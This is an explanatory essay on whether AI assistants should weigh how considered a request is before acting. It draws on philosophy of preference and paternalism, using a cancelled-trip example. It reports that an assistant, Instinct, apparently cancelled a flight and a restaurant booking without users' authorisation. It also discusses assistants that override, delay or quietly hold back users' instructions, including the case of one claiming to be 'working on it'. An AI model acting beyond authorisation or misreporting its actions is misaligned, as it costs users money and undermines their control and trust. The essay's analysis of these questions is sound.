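# Should AI assistants weigh how considered a request seems before acting on it?

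## What makes a request offhand or considered?

People give AI assistants instructions in every state of mind. Some have thought for a week about what they want, while others are angry, late for a train or joking, and the words they type can be exactly the same. Early chatbots mostly wrote answers, and users then did whatever needed doing themselves. Newer assistants can do much of it for them, because users connect them to email, calendars, files and payment cards. Whether an assistant should consider how much thought seems to lie behind an instruction before acting on it is partly a practical question about mistakes and their consequences, and partly a moral one about who gets to decide what a person really wants.

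### From answering to acting

OpenAI launched its personal assistants, called Dots, in September 2026. Each one runs on a separate computer in the cloud, with a web browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Their tasks include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements, CBS News reported at the launch in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that by December they could also sign in to websites through a password manager. Dots keep working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so a user can type one line at night and find the job finished in the morning.

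A person who wanted to cancel a trip used to have to find the booking, log in, read the notice about the fee and press a button. Most of those steps were just inconveniences, but each gave the person a chance to reconsider. An assistant can complete them all within seconds of a remark about cancelling, and the user may never see the notice.

Instinct, an assistant that people reach through the same messaging apps they use to grumble to friends, has reportedly acted without its users' permission. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a post by a user who asked the bot to look up a flight's cancellation terms. It reportedly cancelled the flight before showing him what that would cost. Another user reported a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant table he had never authorised. These are second-hand accounts of software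 errors, and neither user had been hasty, but they suggest that a message can now lead to a charge with few checks in between.

Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. The airline's reasons included unintended purchases, account changes and spent air miles, according to Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI's payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, requires the user to review the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approve it with a check such as a fingerprint. These steps establish who is approving and what they are buying, but not whether they have thought about wanting it, since a user can approve with a fingerprint just as quickly in a rage as when calm.

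### One message at one in the morning

Suppose a user has had a quarrel and, at one in the morning, writes "ugh, just cancel the whole trip" to an assistant with access to email and bookings. Cancelling forfeits $400.

The assistant understands the request and can find the bookings, so it could cancel them right away. But the six-word message doesn't show whether the sender will still want that in the morning. One sender might wake up relieved to be free of the trip and think $400 a fair price. Another might have made up by breakfast, then open the inbox and find the cancellation notices.

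An offhand request is one that someone makes with little or no thought about whether they want its consequences. A considered request is one that someone makes after weighing its main consequences and the alternatives. These terms describe how a request came about, whereas momentary and reflective preferences concern what the person wants. A momentary preference is what a person wants when they ask, in whatever mood or hurry they are in. A reflective preference is what they want, or would want, after thinking the matter over calmly.

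An offhand request can still match what the person would want after thinking about it. Someone who mutters "turn the heating down" on the way to bed has given it no thought, but would say the same after an hour's reflection. Most everyday instructions are probably like that. An offhand request is a problem only when what the person wants in the moment differs from what they would want on reflection, as may happen with a request made at one in the morning.

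In Goethe-Institut's *The binge-watching problem*, Emma Engström imagines a user who makes two conflicting requests to a voice assistant, Alice. On a Saturday, the user asks for no new episodes after 11.30 p.m. on weekdays, because they keep arriving late for morning meetings. On Tuesday at 11.45 p.m., they ask for the next episode. A follow-up post, AI Futures' *Voice Assistants Become Choice Assistants?*, imagines two designs for Alice. One treats choices as proof of preferences, so if the user usually binge-watches on weekdays, it starts the next episode before anyone asks. The other arranges the options to steer the user towards their long-term goal.

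Tuesday's request could be the considered one, even though it looks momentary and Saturday's instruction looks reflective. The user may remember the rule and decide to make an exception because the next day's meeting has moved to the afternoon. Engström also mentions that Alice may have proposed the cutback, which makes it less clear that Saturday's instruction came from the user's own reflection.

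Software designers faced this difficulty long before assistants could book flights. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) asked which point in time reflects what a user really wants, such as the most recent one or an average over the last day or year. They found no agreed answer in their field. They also discuss a proposal by other researchers that a good outcome is one the chooser is, or would be, satisfied with in retrospect, after gaining the relevant knowledge and experience. This is close to a reflective preference, but satisfaction in retrospect can depend on events that no amount of thought would have revealed. A person can calmly decide to pay for a beach holiday and regret it after a week of rain, even though the decision was a considered one.

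None of this settles whether considered preferences deserve more weight, though many people feel that what they want after thinking it over is more truly their own.

### A matter of degree

Most requests fall somewhere between offhand and considered. The user with the trip might send the same message after looking up the fee, after a night's sleep, or after a week of talking it through with the other traveller, with more thought behind it each time.

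Time is only a rough measure of how considered a request is. A frequent traveller can decide on a trip in two seconds and decide well, because they did the thinking years ago, over dozens of earlier bookings. Someone who wants to book a trip after a quarrel can lie awake for three hours going over the quarrel without thinking about the money or about travelling alone.

A user may also have thought carefully about one part of a request but not another. Perhaps they had doubts about the trip for a month, and the quarrel was only the final reason not to go. Then their wish not to go is well considered, but they may never have thought about the $400 fee. An assistant that mentioned the fee would be telling them the one thing they hadn't considered, but it would be a mistake for it to reopen the whole decision.

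How much thought a request needs depends on what is at stake. Nobody needs to weigh alternatives before asking for a song, but two seconds of thought seem too little for a message to an employer or the deletion of ten years of photographs. It therefore makes little sense to call a request "too offhand" without saying what acting on it would do.

### Five things that haste is easily confused with

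A request can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with how considered it is, and the remedies differ.

A request can be clear without being considered, because clarity is only about whether the assistant can tell what the user is asking for. "Delete every photo of my ex, permanently, now" is clear but may be rash. A person may also spend a month deciding to move their savings "somewhere safer" and still leave the assistant with no idea where. OpenAI advised users of its earlier ChatGPT agent to avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". This is good advice for preventing misunderstandings, but it doesn't prevent requests made in anger. Similarly, if a user with two upcoming trips says to cancel "my trip", asking "Which trip?" will identify the right one but won't reveal whether the user really wants to cancel it.

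Sincerity concerns whether the user is making a request at all. A user who writes "great, book me a one-way ticket to the moon" after a bad meeting is joking and never wants a ticket, whereas someone who makes an offhand request means it when they say it. Venting lies somewhere in between, and the "ugh" in the trip message could as easily mean that the user is complaining as that they want the assistant to act.

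Accuracy concerns slips, such as typing $5,000 instead of $500. In the 1960s the computer scientist Warren Teitelman argued that machines should correct such errors, a philosophy he called "Do What I Mean". Lyngs and colleagues recount that critics said his systems instead did what Teitelman would have meant. This objection is stronger for offhand requests. Correcting a slip restores what the user intended when typing, and the user can usually confirm the correction at a glance. But an assistant that holds back because the user seems upset is setting aside something the user did intend, based on a guess about what they would think later. If that guess comes from the designer's idea of a sensible person, the assistant follows the designer's preferences while treating them as the user's.

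Competence is the ability to weigh consequences, and a request is considered when the person has used that ability. A nine-year-old who has planned for weeks to buy a pony with a parent's card has thought hard about it but still isn't in a position to decide, while competent adults often make offhand requests. Alcohol makes the two harder to tell apart, because it weakens judgement and makes people quicker to act. In the Goethe-Institut's example, a slurring user asks Alice to buy illegal drugs, but an assistant would have reason to refuse that request from a sober person too. A drunk user who wants to message a former partner at 2 a.m. is a clearer example, because an assistant would usually have no reason to refuse if the user were sober.

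How considered a request is doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Someone can study the restaurant trade for a year, talk to accountants, and then put their whole pension into a friend's failing bistro. That decision may be foolish, but it is thoroughly considered. An offhand request can also be wise, such as "oh fine, book the dentist". An assistant that assumes every bad idea is hasty will question people about decisions they made long ago.

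### The king's outburst

The best-known story of a remark that listeners took as an order is about Henry II of England. At Christmas 1170, he was at his castle at Bures in Normandy, years into a dispute with Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, over the powers of crown and church. News came that Becket had excommunicated several bishops who supported the king. According to tradition, Henry cried out, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?" That wording derives from a book published in 1740. In the account by Edward Grim, who was present at Becket's death and wrote his biography, the king instead rages at the "miserable drones and traitors" of his own household for letting a low-born clerk treat their lord with contempt.

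Neither version of Henry's remark contains an instruction. Four knights set off for Canterbury anyway, apparently to make Becket lift the excommunications or force him back to Normandy. He resisted, and they killed him. Even at the time, nobody believed Henry had directly ordered the killing, but he did public penance for it.

The knights' reaction was understandable. Henry had shouted at his household, which included them, and they probably thought that doing nothing would look like treachery. But they needed to find out whether the king was asking for anything, what he was asking for, and whether he would still want it once he had calmed down, and they left without doing so. Their journey took several days, during which the king could in principle have sent someone after them. A user whose assistant can log in to an airline's website has no comparable time to stop it.

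People now use the phrase for a hint that lets a powerful person get something done and deny having asked for it. A user could give an obliging assistant the same kind of hint. If the assistant asks "Do you want me to do this?", the user has to say yes or no, and the answer shows whose decision it was.

### What an assistant can do with a doubtful request

An assistant's possible responses range from obeying a request to refusing it. The responses below run from least to most intrusive, where "intrusive" means getting in the way of what the user asked for at the time they asked.

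| Response | What the assistant does about the trip | Where the user stands in the morning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Cancels every booking at once | $400 poorer, with a set of cancellation emails |
| Act in a way the user can undo | Cancels only what the user can rebook at no cost, such as a restaurant table | Able to restore everything |
| Act and flag a concern | Cancels everything and points out the $400 loss | $400 poorer, but aware of it |
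| Ask | States the fee and waits for a yes | Still booked, unless they said yes |
| Delay | Sets the cancellation for nine o'clock and tells the user so | Free to call it off before nine |
| Decline | Leaves the bookings alone and says so | Still booked, and obliged to cancel by hand if they meant it |

An assistant that asks first is using a confirmation step, a question the user must answer before it acts. Delaying amounts to a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which the decision is on hold or the user can undo it.

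The least intrusive response can do more harm than a more intrusive one. Cancelling the bookings at once doesn't interfere with the user, but it may cost them $400, and a concern raised afterwards comes too late to save the money. Whether the assistant can act reversibly depends on the task. It can move files to a recycling folder instead of erasing them, but it can't recover a forfeited fare. Leaving the bookings alone can also cost the user money, because someone who really did want to cancel may face a higher fee the next day. Engström makes a related point about Alice, who "may not have a passive choice" in the way a bystander does.

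How the assistant asks also matters. Engström describes a mild option, in which Alice reminds the user of Saturday's resolution and asks whether they would like to continue anyway. Alice may know from experience that mild reminders never work on this user, so Engström also describes stronger ones: an indignant tone, pictures of the dream house that a promotion would pay for, a blank screen and an alarm. Some of these are still phrased as questions or information, but they are meant to get a particular answer. "Cancelling forfeits $400. Shall I go ahead?" leaves the decision with the user, while "Are you really going to throw away $400 over one argument?" asks the same thing but pressures them not to cancel.

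The steps also overlap. If the user put the phone down right after sending the message, a question from the assistant at one in the morning delays the action until they wake up.

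## Do considered preferences carry more authority than momentary ones?

The case for giving considered requests more weight fits into three lines:

- An assistant should serve what its user really wants.
- What a person wants after thinking something over is a better guide to what they really want than what they want on impulse.
- So a request that the user has thought over deserves more weight than one that they haven't.

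A user who asks an assistant at one in the morning to cancel a trip may change their mind by breakfast. If the breakfast preference is the better guide, the assistant has some reason to be careful with the night-time request.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion should be applied carefully. The fact that someone hasn't thought a request over doesn't mean they would reject it if they did, and people would stand by many offhand requests, like the one to turn the heating down.

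A considered preference could have more authority than a momentary one in two senses. It might be better evidence of what is good for a person, or it might be more fully that person's own, so that acting on it respects them in a way that acting on a whim doesn't. Philosophers have defended both ideas, with different arguments.

### Serving a person and obeying an instruction

A user could reject the first premise and say that an assistant should simply do as it is told. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, offer some support for this. Welfare economists usually write as if advising a planner who wants to make people better off. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden suggest treating public officials as the citizens' agents instead. Citizens who know that their choices shift with circumstances might still want their agents to respect those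 choices. Likewise, a user might say, "I know I'm rash at night, but cancel it when I tell you to." This user regards the instruction as a decision and doesn't want the assistant to treat it as a clue about their state of mind.

People expect more than obedience from anyone who helps them. The economist John Harsanyi described a man, Ron, with pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron mistakenly believes that B is, and asks for B. A friend who knows the facts and fetches B without mentioning the mistake has followed the instruction but let Ron down. So the first premise is plausible in a moderate form. What the user really wants matters, and so does the fact that they have made a decision. John Stuart Mill and Joel Feinberg wrote classic works on what to do when the two conflict. They can conflict only if what a person "really" wants can differ from what they ask for, and that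 claim needs its own defence.

### Wanting to want something

In his influential paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as the wish not to crave the drug. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

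Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict hates it and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by a desire he wishes were powerless. The willing addict is glad of his craving. The third, a "wanton," doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Pomona College's teaching notes on Frankfurt's paper explain that free will consists in being free to will what one wants to will, a freedom the unwilling addict lacks.

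A user who writes "book the casino hotel again, I hate that I keep doing this" has expressed a desire and also disowned it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that a person can act wantonly with respect to a single desire. Most offhand requests are closer to this, since someone who sends a request without thinking hasn't yet taken a stand for or against the desire behind it.

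Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are only more desires. He asked what gives them "any special relation to 'oneself'". If a first-order desire needs approval from a higher-order one, the higher-order desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a person can end this regress with a "decisive commitment", which Watson thought arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted this idea was "terribly obscure".

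Frankfurt later answered the regress with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures, checks it by another method and gets the same total can reasonably stop because they don't expect another check to change the answer, not because they have decreed it right. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later work ends the regress, but argues that it still doesn't sufficiently account for what makes someone a person.

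An assistant doesn't need a theory of personhood, and the arithmetic comparison may be the most useful part of the debate for it. A considered request has more authority because further thought is unlikely to overturn it, even if no "higher" part of the mind issued it. Frankfurt's distinction also doesn't fully match the one between considered and offhand requests. An unwilling addict can spend a week carefully planning how to get the drug without endorsing the plan. Someone else can endorse a desire as soon as they notice it.

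### What a better-informed self would want

Harsanyi came to the idea of real wants as a utilitarian. He thought that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them, but he found it absurd that other people should be as obliged to help with someone's utterly unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. He therefore separated manifest preferences from true preferences. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions that hinder choice at the time. A furious message at one in the morning could illustrate these. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

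Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, tested a later version of this view on drug addiction. He argued that the only way to decide an addict's true interests is to find out the addict's own well-considered judgement. If the addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help, that is his real preference, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. If he carefully concludes the opposite, others have to accept that too. Most patients in severe pain will want to keep taking their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred "to think in torment" to not thinking clearly. The answer depends on the person, which makes Harsanyi's test more attractive than a designer's fixed idea of sensible behaviour.

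In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for sorting desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt counts only the desires that survive this process as rational.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want, rather than what the informed version would want for themselves. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The distinction matters because the two versions have different needs. A Lonnie who knew everything would not need a doctor, but he would want the actual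 Lonnie to see one.

Critics replied that nobody could occupy this fully informed standpoint. David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare possible lives, an adviser would have to know each from the inside, and that having some experiences makes others impossible. A person who has spent years in a city can no longer find out what village life is like for someone who has known nothing else. A defender could suppose that the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, but it is hard to see why anyone should trust the adviser's reactions after that. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see the ordinary person's limited life much as ordinary people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it wasn't worth living.

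Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a timid or incurious person would have to stop being timid or incurious to take in every relevant fact vividly. The result might be someone so different in character that the original person has no reason to care what they recommend.

Both objections are strong against a theory of what makes a whole life go well, but they are weaker in the case of the trip. The only relevant facts are the fee, whether rebooking is possible, and perhaps what the quarrel was about, and learning that cancelling costs $400 doesn't change who the user is. The objections grow stronger as decisions become larger. A user can't learn from any list of facts what they would want after ten years in another country, and an assistant that claimed to know would be guessing how those years would change them.

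Harsanyi's definition also combines information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind, and an assistant can't provide all three equally well. It can give Ron the facts about pneumonia in a sentence, but it has no comparable way to calm an angry person.

### When the impulse is the better guide

People whose careful thinking leads them astray pose a different problem for the second premise. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows has taught him that helping Jim is theft. He thinks it over, his conscience torments him, and he decides to turn Jim in. He sets off in a canoe and meets two armed men hunting for runaways. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't go through with it and says "white". Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

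Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's lie to the men is more than a lucky failure of nerve and that he deserves credit for it. On her reading, his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person much like himself, and he responds to that when he lies, although he couldn't put it into words. He acts for a good reason even though he acts against his own best judgement.

Huck was mistaken about right and wrong, but the premise is about what a person really wants, so another of Arpaly's cases fits it better. Emily has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but once she starts she feels restless and unhappy. One day she quits, which she considers a lapse. In fact the programme suits her badly, and she has been unhappy because of good reasons to leave that she hadn't consciously recognised.

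Harsanyi calls preferences that involve little or no deliberation "unreasoned". He traces them to a largely unconscious process of learning, in which people become more inclined to repeat what has satisfied them and less inclined to repeat what has frustrated them. He thinks this process usually benefits people but misleads them when they apply a lesson too broadly, as when someone dislikes a stranger whose accent recalls a bad teacher. He also warns that people sometimes talk themselves into preferences they think are fashionable or sophisticated. Reflection is especially prone to this problem, because a person who stops to ask what they want may settle on a preference they would like others to think they have.

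A defender of full-information accounts can say that Huck hadn't reflected enough, and that he would have approved of what he did in the canoe if he had questioned what he was taught about slavery. That is probably true, but it defends the judgement Huck would have reached under better conditions and abandons the one he did reach. Later in the novel he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, feels washed clean of sin, then remembers their journey and tears the letter up. An assistant that gave more weight to the more deliberate instruction might well have sent the letter. When a user suddenly balks at a plan they have thought about for months, their reluctance may be informative, so the assistant shouldn't dismiss it as nerves.

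### The rational agent inside the person

Behavioural economists keep finding that people's choices vary with things that shouldn't matter, such as how hungry they are when they order a snack for the following week. Many treat this variation as error and try to work out what each person would have chosen without it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it assumes each human being contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. They argue that psychology gives no support for such an agent.

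In their thought experiment, Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria, and takes whichever is more prominent on the counter. A planner who wants to respect his real preference tries to work out what he would choose without any failings of attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. So the economists imagine SuperReasoner, who has none of these failings but shares Joe's tastes and feelings. He knows exactly how much better the fruit is for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle which one he prefers. If they don't, he is still drawn, as Joe is, to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. In that case, removing Joe's mistakes doesn't reveal a hidden preference for fruit, because he may never have had one.

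Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. His example is someone who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, binges anyway, and regrets each binge straight afterwards. He argued that her other attitudes are enough to show that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational. Some defenders of purification develop this by asking what the person would prefer if her beliefs, aims and preferences were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to those she has now. Infante and colleagues answered Hausman in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising, but his example didn't persuade them.

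The two sides disagree less about easy cases. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it buys the same electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff, because people prefer to pay less for the same thing. An assistant can correct that sort of error without relying much on contested philosophy. The regretful binger is a somewhat harder case, though most of her attitudes favor the same choice. Joe's lunch is harder still, and perhaps so is the trip after the quarrel, because there may be no settled preference to find.

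Inconsistency between choices also doesn't show which one is wrong. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who already owned a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Neither figure is obviously the true value.

Careful reflection doesn't always settle the matter either, as a story about the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates. He considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

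| Choice | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Like many people, Savage wanted the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second, a combination that his own theory of rational choice rules out. So he redescribed each choice as a draw from a hundred lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he picked, so he could ignore them. With the other eleven, he faced the same decision both times: $500,000 for sure, or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the sure $500,000, reversed his second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error.

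He was entitled to make up his mind that way, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his sequence of reflections led to the only correct answer. Someone who trusted their feeling about the second choice more could have reversed the first instead. Everyday reflection has the same difficulty, because there is no single correct way to do it. The user with the trip might picture the hotel, add up the costs, ring a sister or sleep on it, and each method could lead to a different decision.

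Reflection is still useful. If the user still wants to keep the trip after picturing the hotel, adding up the costs and sleeping on it, it hardly matters which method was best. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a similar approach in economics. They respect the preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and accept that the remaining cases are ambiguous. In those cases, the user has to settle the question by making a decision, and nobody else can find the answer for them.

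### The second episode

Sometimes a person's preferences change and then change back. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) begins with someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break. The person's ranking of the possible outcomes goes like this:

| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
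| After the first episode | Two | One | None |
| After the second episode | One | None | Two |

Once the first episode ends, this person prefers to watch another. If acting rationally means doing what best satisfies one's preferences at the time, they should watch it. But someone who foresees this before starting will see that they must choose between two episodes and none, and will watch none, even though they always prefer one episode to none. Giving in leaves them worse off by the standards they hold before and afterwards, while resisting means acting against what they want now. Philosophers call this the temptation problem.

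One solution, proposed by David Gauthier, is to judge ways of deciding instead of single acts. Someone who sticks to their resolutions seems to do better overall than someone who reconsiders them each time. Thoma objects that "better" needs a fixed standard, and temptation changes that standard too. After the first episode, the best policy by the viewer's current preferences is to keep every resolution except this one.

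Edward McClennen treated the matter as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, since both prefer one episode to none. But if the two selves are separate people, the later one never agreed to cooperate. If they are the same person, that person has changed their mind, and people don't normally owe it to themselves to act on preferences they have dropped.

Thoma suggests that we stop treating preferences as the final standard. Preferences rest on longer-lasting desires and concerns, such as wanting to get the day's work done, and a momentary preference can represent these badly. If the underlying concerns consistently favour watching only one episode, the viewer who plays a second is making a mistake by their own standards, and we don't need a special theory of resolutions to explain why. The old ranking comes back so soon that this is some evidence the concerns never changed.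 This would help explain why the binge-watcher who asks the imagined assistant Alice for no late episodes on weekdays seems to have a claim on Alice at 11.45 p.m. on a Tuesday.

Careful consideration isn't conclusive evidence of what someone cares about, though. Thoma mentions a case from Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman decides in advance, on good information, to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her momentary preference may better express what she cares about. She may have made her plan calmly, but she knows more about the pain now. An assistant or a doctor who held her to the plan because it was considered would be making a cruel mistake.

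People sometimes give in to temptation while still believing that they are choosing badly. Cosmos Institute's *The Last Temptation of Claude* describes this as weakness of will, which the Greeks called *akrasia*. Thoma's viewer, by contrast, has at least temporarily stopped preferring the plan. The difference can show in a request. "I know I'll regret this, but play another" includes the user's own current objection. An assistant that holds back when the user says "play another, I've earned it" has no such objection to cite, so it has to rely on its own view of the user's deeper concerns.

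### Thinking it over and being imagined to

The arguments for considered preferences draw on two easily confused kinds of reflection. Actual reflection is thinking the user has done, such as spending a week weighing up the trip. Hypothetical reflection is thinking that someone else imagines the user doing, as when an assistant reasons that this user, once calm, would want to go after all. Frankfurt's addict already has his second-order volitions. Harsanyi's true preferences, Brandt's surviving desires and the advice of Railton's informed Lonnie are hypothetical unless the person has done the thinking.

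Doctors face a similar problem when they have to choose treatments using patients' answers to survey questions about health risks, because the answers often contradict one another. Infante and colleagues discuss work on this problem by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker. If the patient can talk, an interviewer can point out the conflict and ask them to reconsider. If the patient is unconscious, the three researchers propose fitting a psychological model to the answers, replacing the parts of the model they regard as bias with the values that ideal rationality would require, and choosing the option that ranks highest in the corrected model.

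When an unconscious patient needs treatment, a corrected model may be the best available guide. But Infante and colleagues think the doctor should describe it only as a way of tidying the data into a usable form. The calculation doesn't discover a preference the patient already had. By contrast, a patient who reconsiders in an interview ends up with a preference they actually hold.

A guess about what a user would want after reflection carries less authority than the user's actual reflection, partly because the guess is so hard to check. Harsanyi himself says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. If an assistant keeps the trip booked because the user "would have wanted" it, a complaint the next day may not prove the assistant wrong, because the user may still be too upset or poorly informed. A user who has actually thought it over can tell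 the assistant what they concluded, which can show that its guess was mistaken.

Whoever imagines what a person would want on reflection also chooses how long the person reflects, which facts come up, and in what mood. Lyngs and colleagues dramatise these problems in a fictional company meeting, where a researcher proposes a product that steers people towards whatever they would least regret on careful review. A colleague protests that it is disrespectful to override someone's present desires for the sake of inferred "ideal" ones. The company's ethicist adds that regret is a poor guide, because the person might have regretted the alternative even more.

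A decision that a user would have made is also not one they have actually made. Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about political theories that rest on agreements people would have made, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind. A hypothetical decision may show what would be good for the user, but it doesn't warrant the respect due to someone's own choice.

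Actual reflection can also fail. Huck reflected and got it wrong, and Ron could think for a week about medicine B without learning that it doesn't work. Sometimes the only way to notice that a person has missed something is to imagine what they would say if they knew it. The assistant should then usually tell them, which takes little effort and lets them reflect on it themselves. A guess that the user might feel differently in the morning is a good reason to mention the $400 fee. If the user replies, "I know about the fee, and I've wanted out of this trip for a month," the assistant has learned that the user has done some actual reflection, and that guess should count for much less.

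## Is holding back from a hasty request paternalistic?

When a user says "ugh, just cancel the whole trip" and an assistant first asks about the $400 fee, it is being careful with the user's money, but the user may ask why a service they pay for is second-guessing them. Moral philosophers would call this a complaint about paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for their own good, without their agreement. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the assistant does, and on whether asking, waiting or refusing to help counts as interference.

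### Dworkin's three conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that one party treats another paternalistically when three things are true:

1. What the first party does, or fails to do, interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person hasn't consented to it.
3. The first party does it only because they believe it will be good for the other person or will further that person's interests or values.

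The third condition concerns motives, so of two assistants that behave identically, one may be paternalistic and the other not. If an assistant asks about the trip because a second traveller would lose their room, it is protecting someone else and so isn't being paternalistic. A payment check designed to stop thieves isn't paternalistic either, even if it sometimes stops an angry customer. Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" makes the condition too strict, since people often interfere for several reasons at once.

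Whether a user has consented depends on what they have arranged with the assistant. Someone who has switched on a setting that says "check with me before giving up more than $100" has agreed to be asked, even if the question annoys them at one in the morning. Dworkin also points out that acting without someone's consent is different from acting against their wishes, because people may not know what others are doing to them. An assistant that quietly held the cancellation until nine, while telling the user it was "working on it", would be acting without consent and also lying.

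Dworkin finds the condition about interference the trickiest. Cancelling everything at once doesn't interfere with the user, whether or not the assistant mentions the fee afterwards. Cancelling only the restaurant table is partly a refusal, because it leaves the flight booked, and the user needs to know that or they may assume the assistant did all they asked. A single question takes the user a few seconds. Dworkin thinks a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a plain statement of the fee seems no worse. If the assistant waits until nine, though, the user's instruction has no effect for eight hours, and if it declines, the instruction has no effect at all.

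### Can a refusal to help interfere with anyone?

It is odd to say that someone interferes with a person just by not doing them a favour. Dworkin gives the example of a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away.

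In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) uses two cases to show why the question is difficult. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have told her she may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't wear earplugs. She wants to see the band Napalm Death tonight. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to protect her hearing. In the second, she can get there only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob is then only withholding his own property, yet many people would still call him paternalistic.

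An assistant is somewhere between the two. The bookings and the airline account belong to the user, who gave the assistant access to them. But the user can also log in and cancel the trip, whereas Fatima has no other way to get to the concert. So the effect of a refusal depends on how hard it would be for the user to do the task alone. Most people would spend ten irritating minutes cancelling a trip. For someone who can't see a screen or type easily, the assistant's refusal may prevent the cancellation altogether, and a user who has left all their bookings to an assistant for years may not know where to start.

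On Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they regard their own judgement as better in some respect. They can do this by failing to act, and while staying within their own rights. The account doesn't depend on how much liberty the other person loses, so an assistant that leaves the trip booked because it has concluded that the user is being silly fits it, even if the user could cancel in a minute.

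On Shiffrin's account, paternalism doesn't require a concern for the other person's welfare, either. Suppose an assistant redirected a user's donation to a charity it rated more highly. It would be acting for the sake of the people the charity helps, but it would still be replacing the user's judgement about the user's own money. Her account suits assistants better than Dworkin's, because an assistant can rarely stop a user from doing something but can easily start making the user's decisions.

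An assistant that asks "Cancelling forfeits $400. Shall I go ahead?" is not being paternalistic by Shiffrin's test, because the user's answer decides what happens. It fails the test if it asks a fourth time, because by then it has reached its own verdict and is waiting for the user to agree.

### What would be wrong with it

Philosophers who agree that an act is paternalistic can still disagree about what is wrong with it, and this affects what an assistant may do. Groll argues that competent adults have a right not to have others act solely for their good unless they have authorised it. Partners in a couple loosely authorise each other to do this, and students authorise their professor, who can therefore demand a draft they would rather not write.

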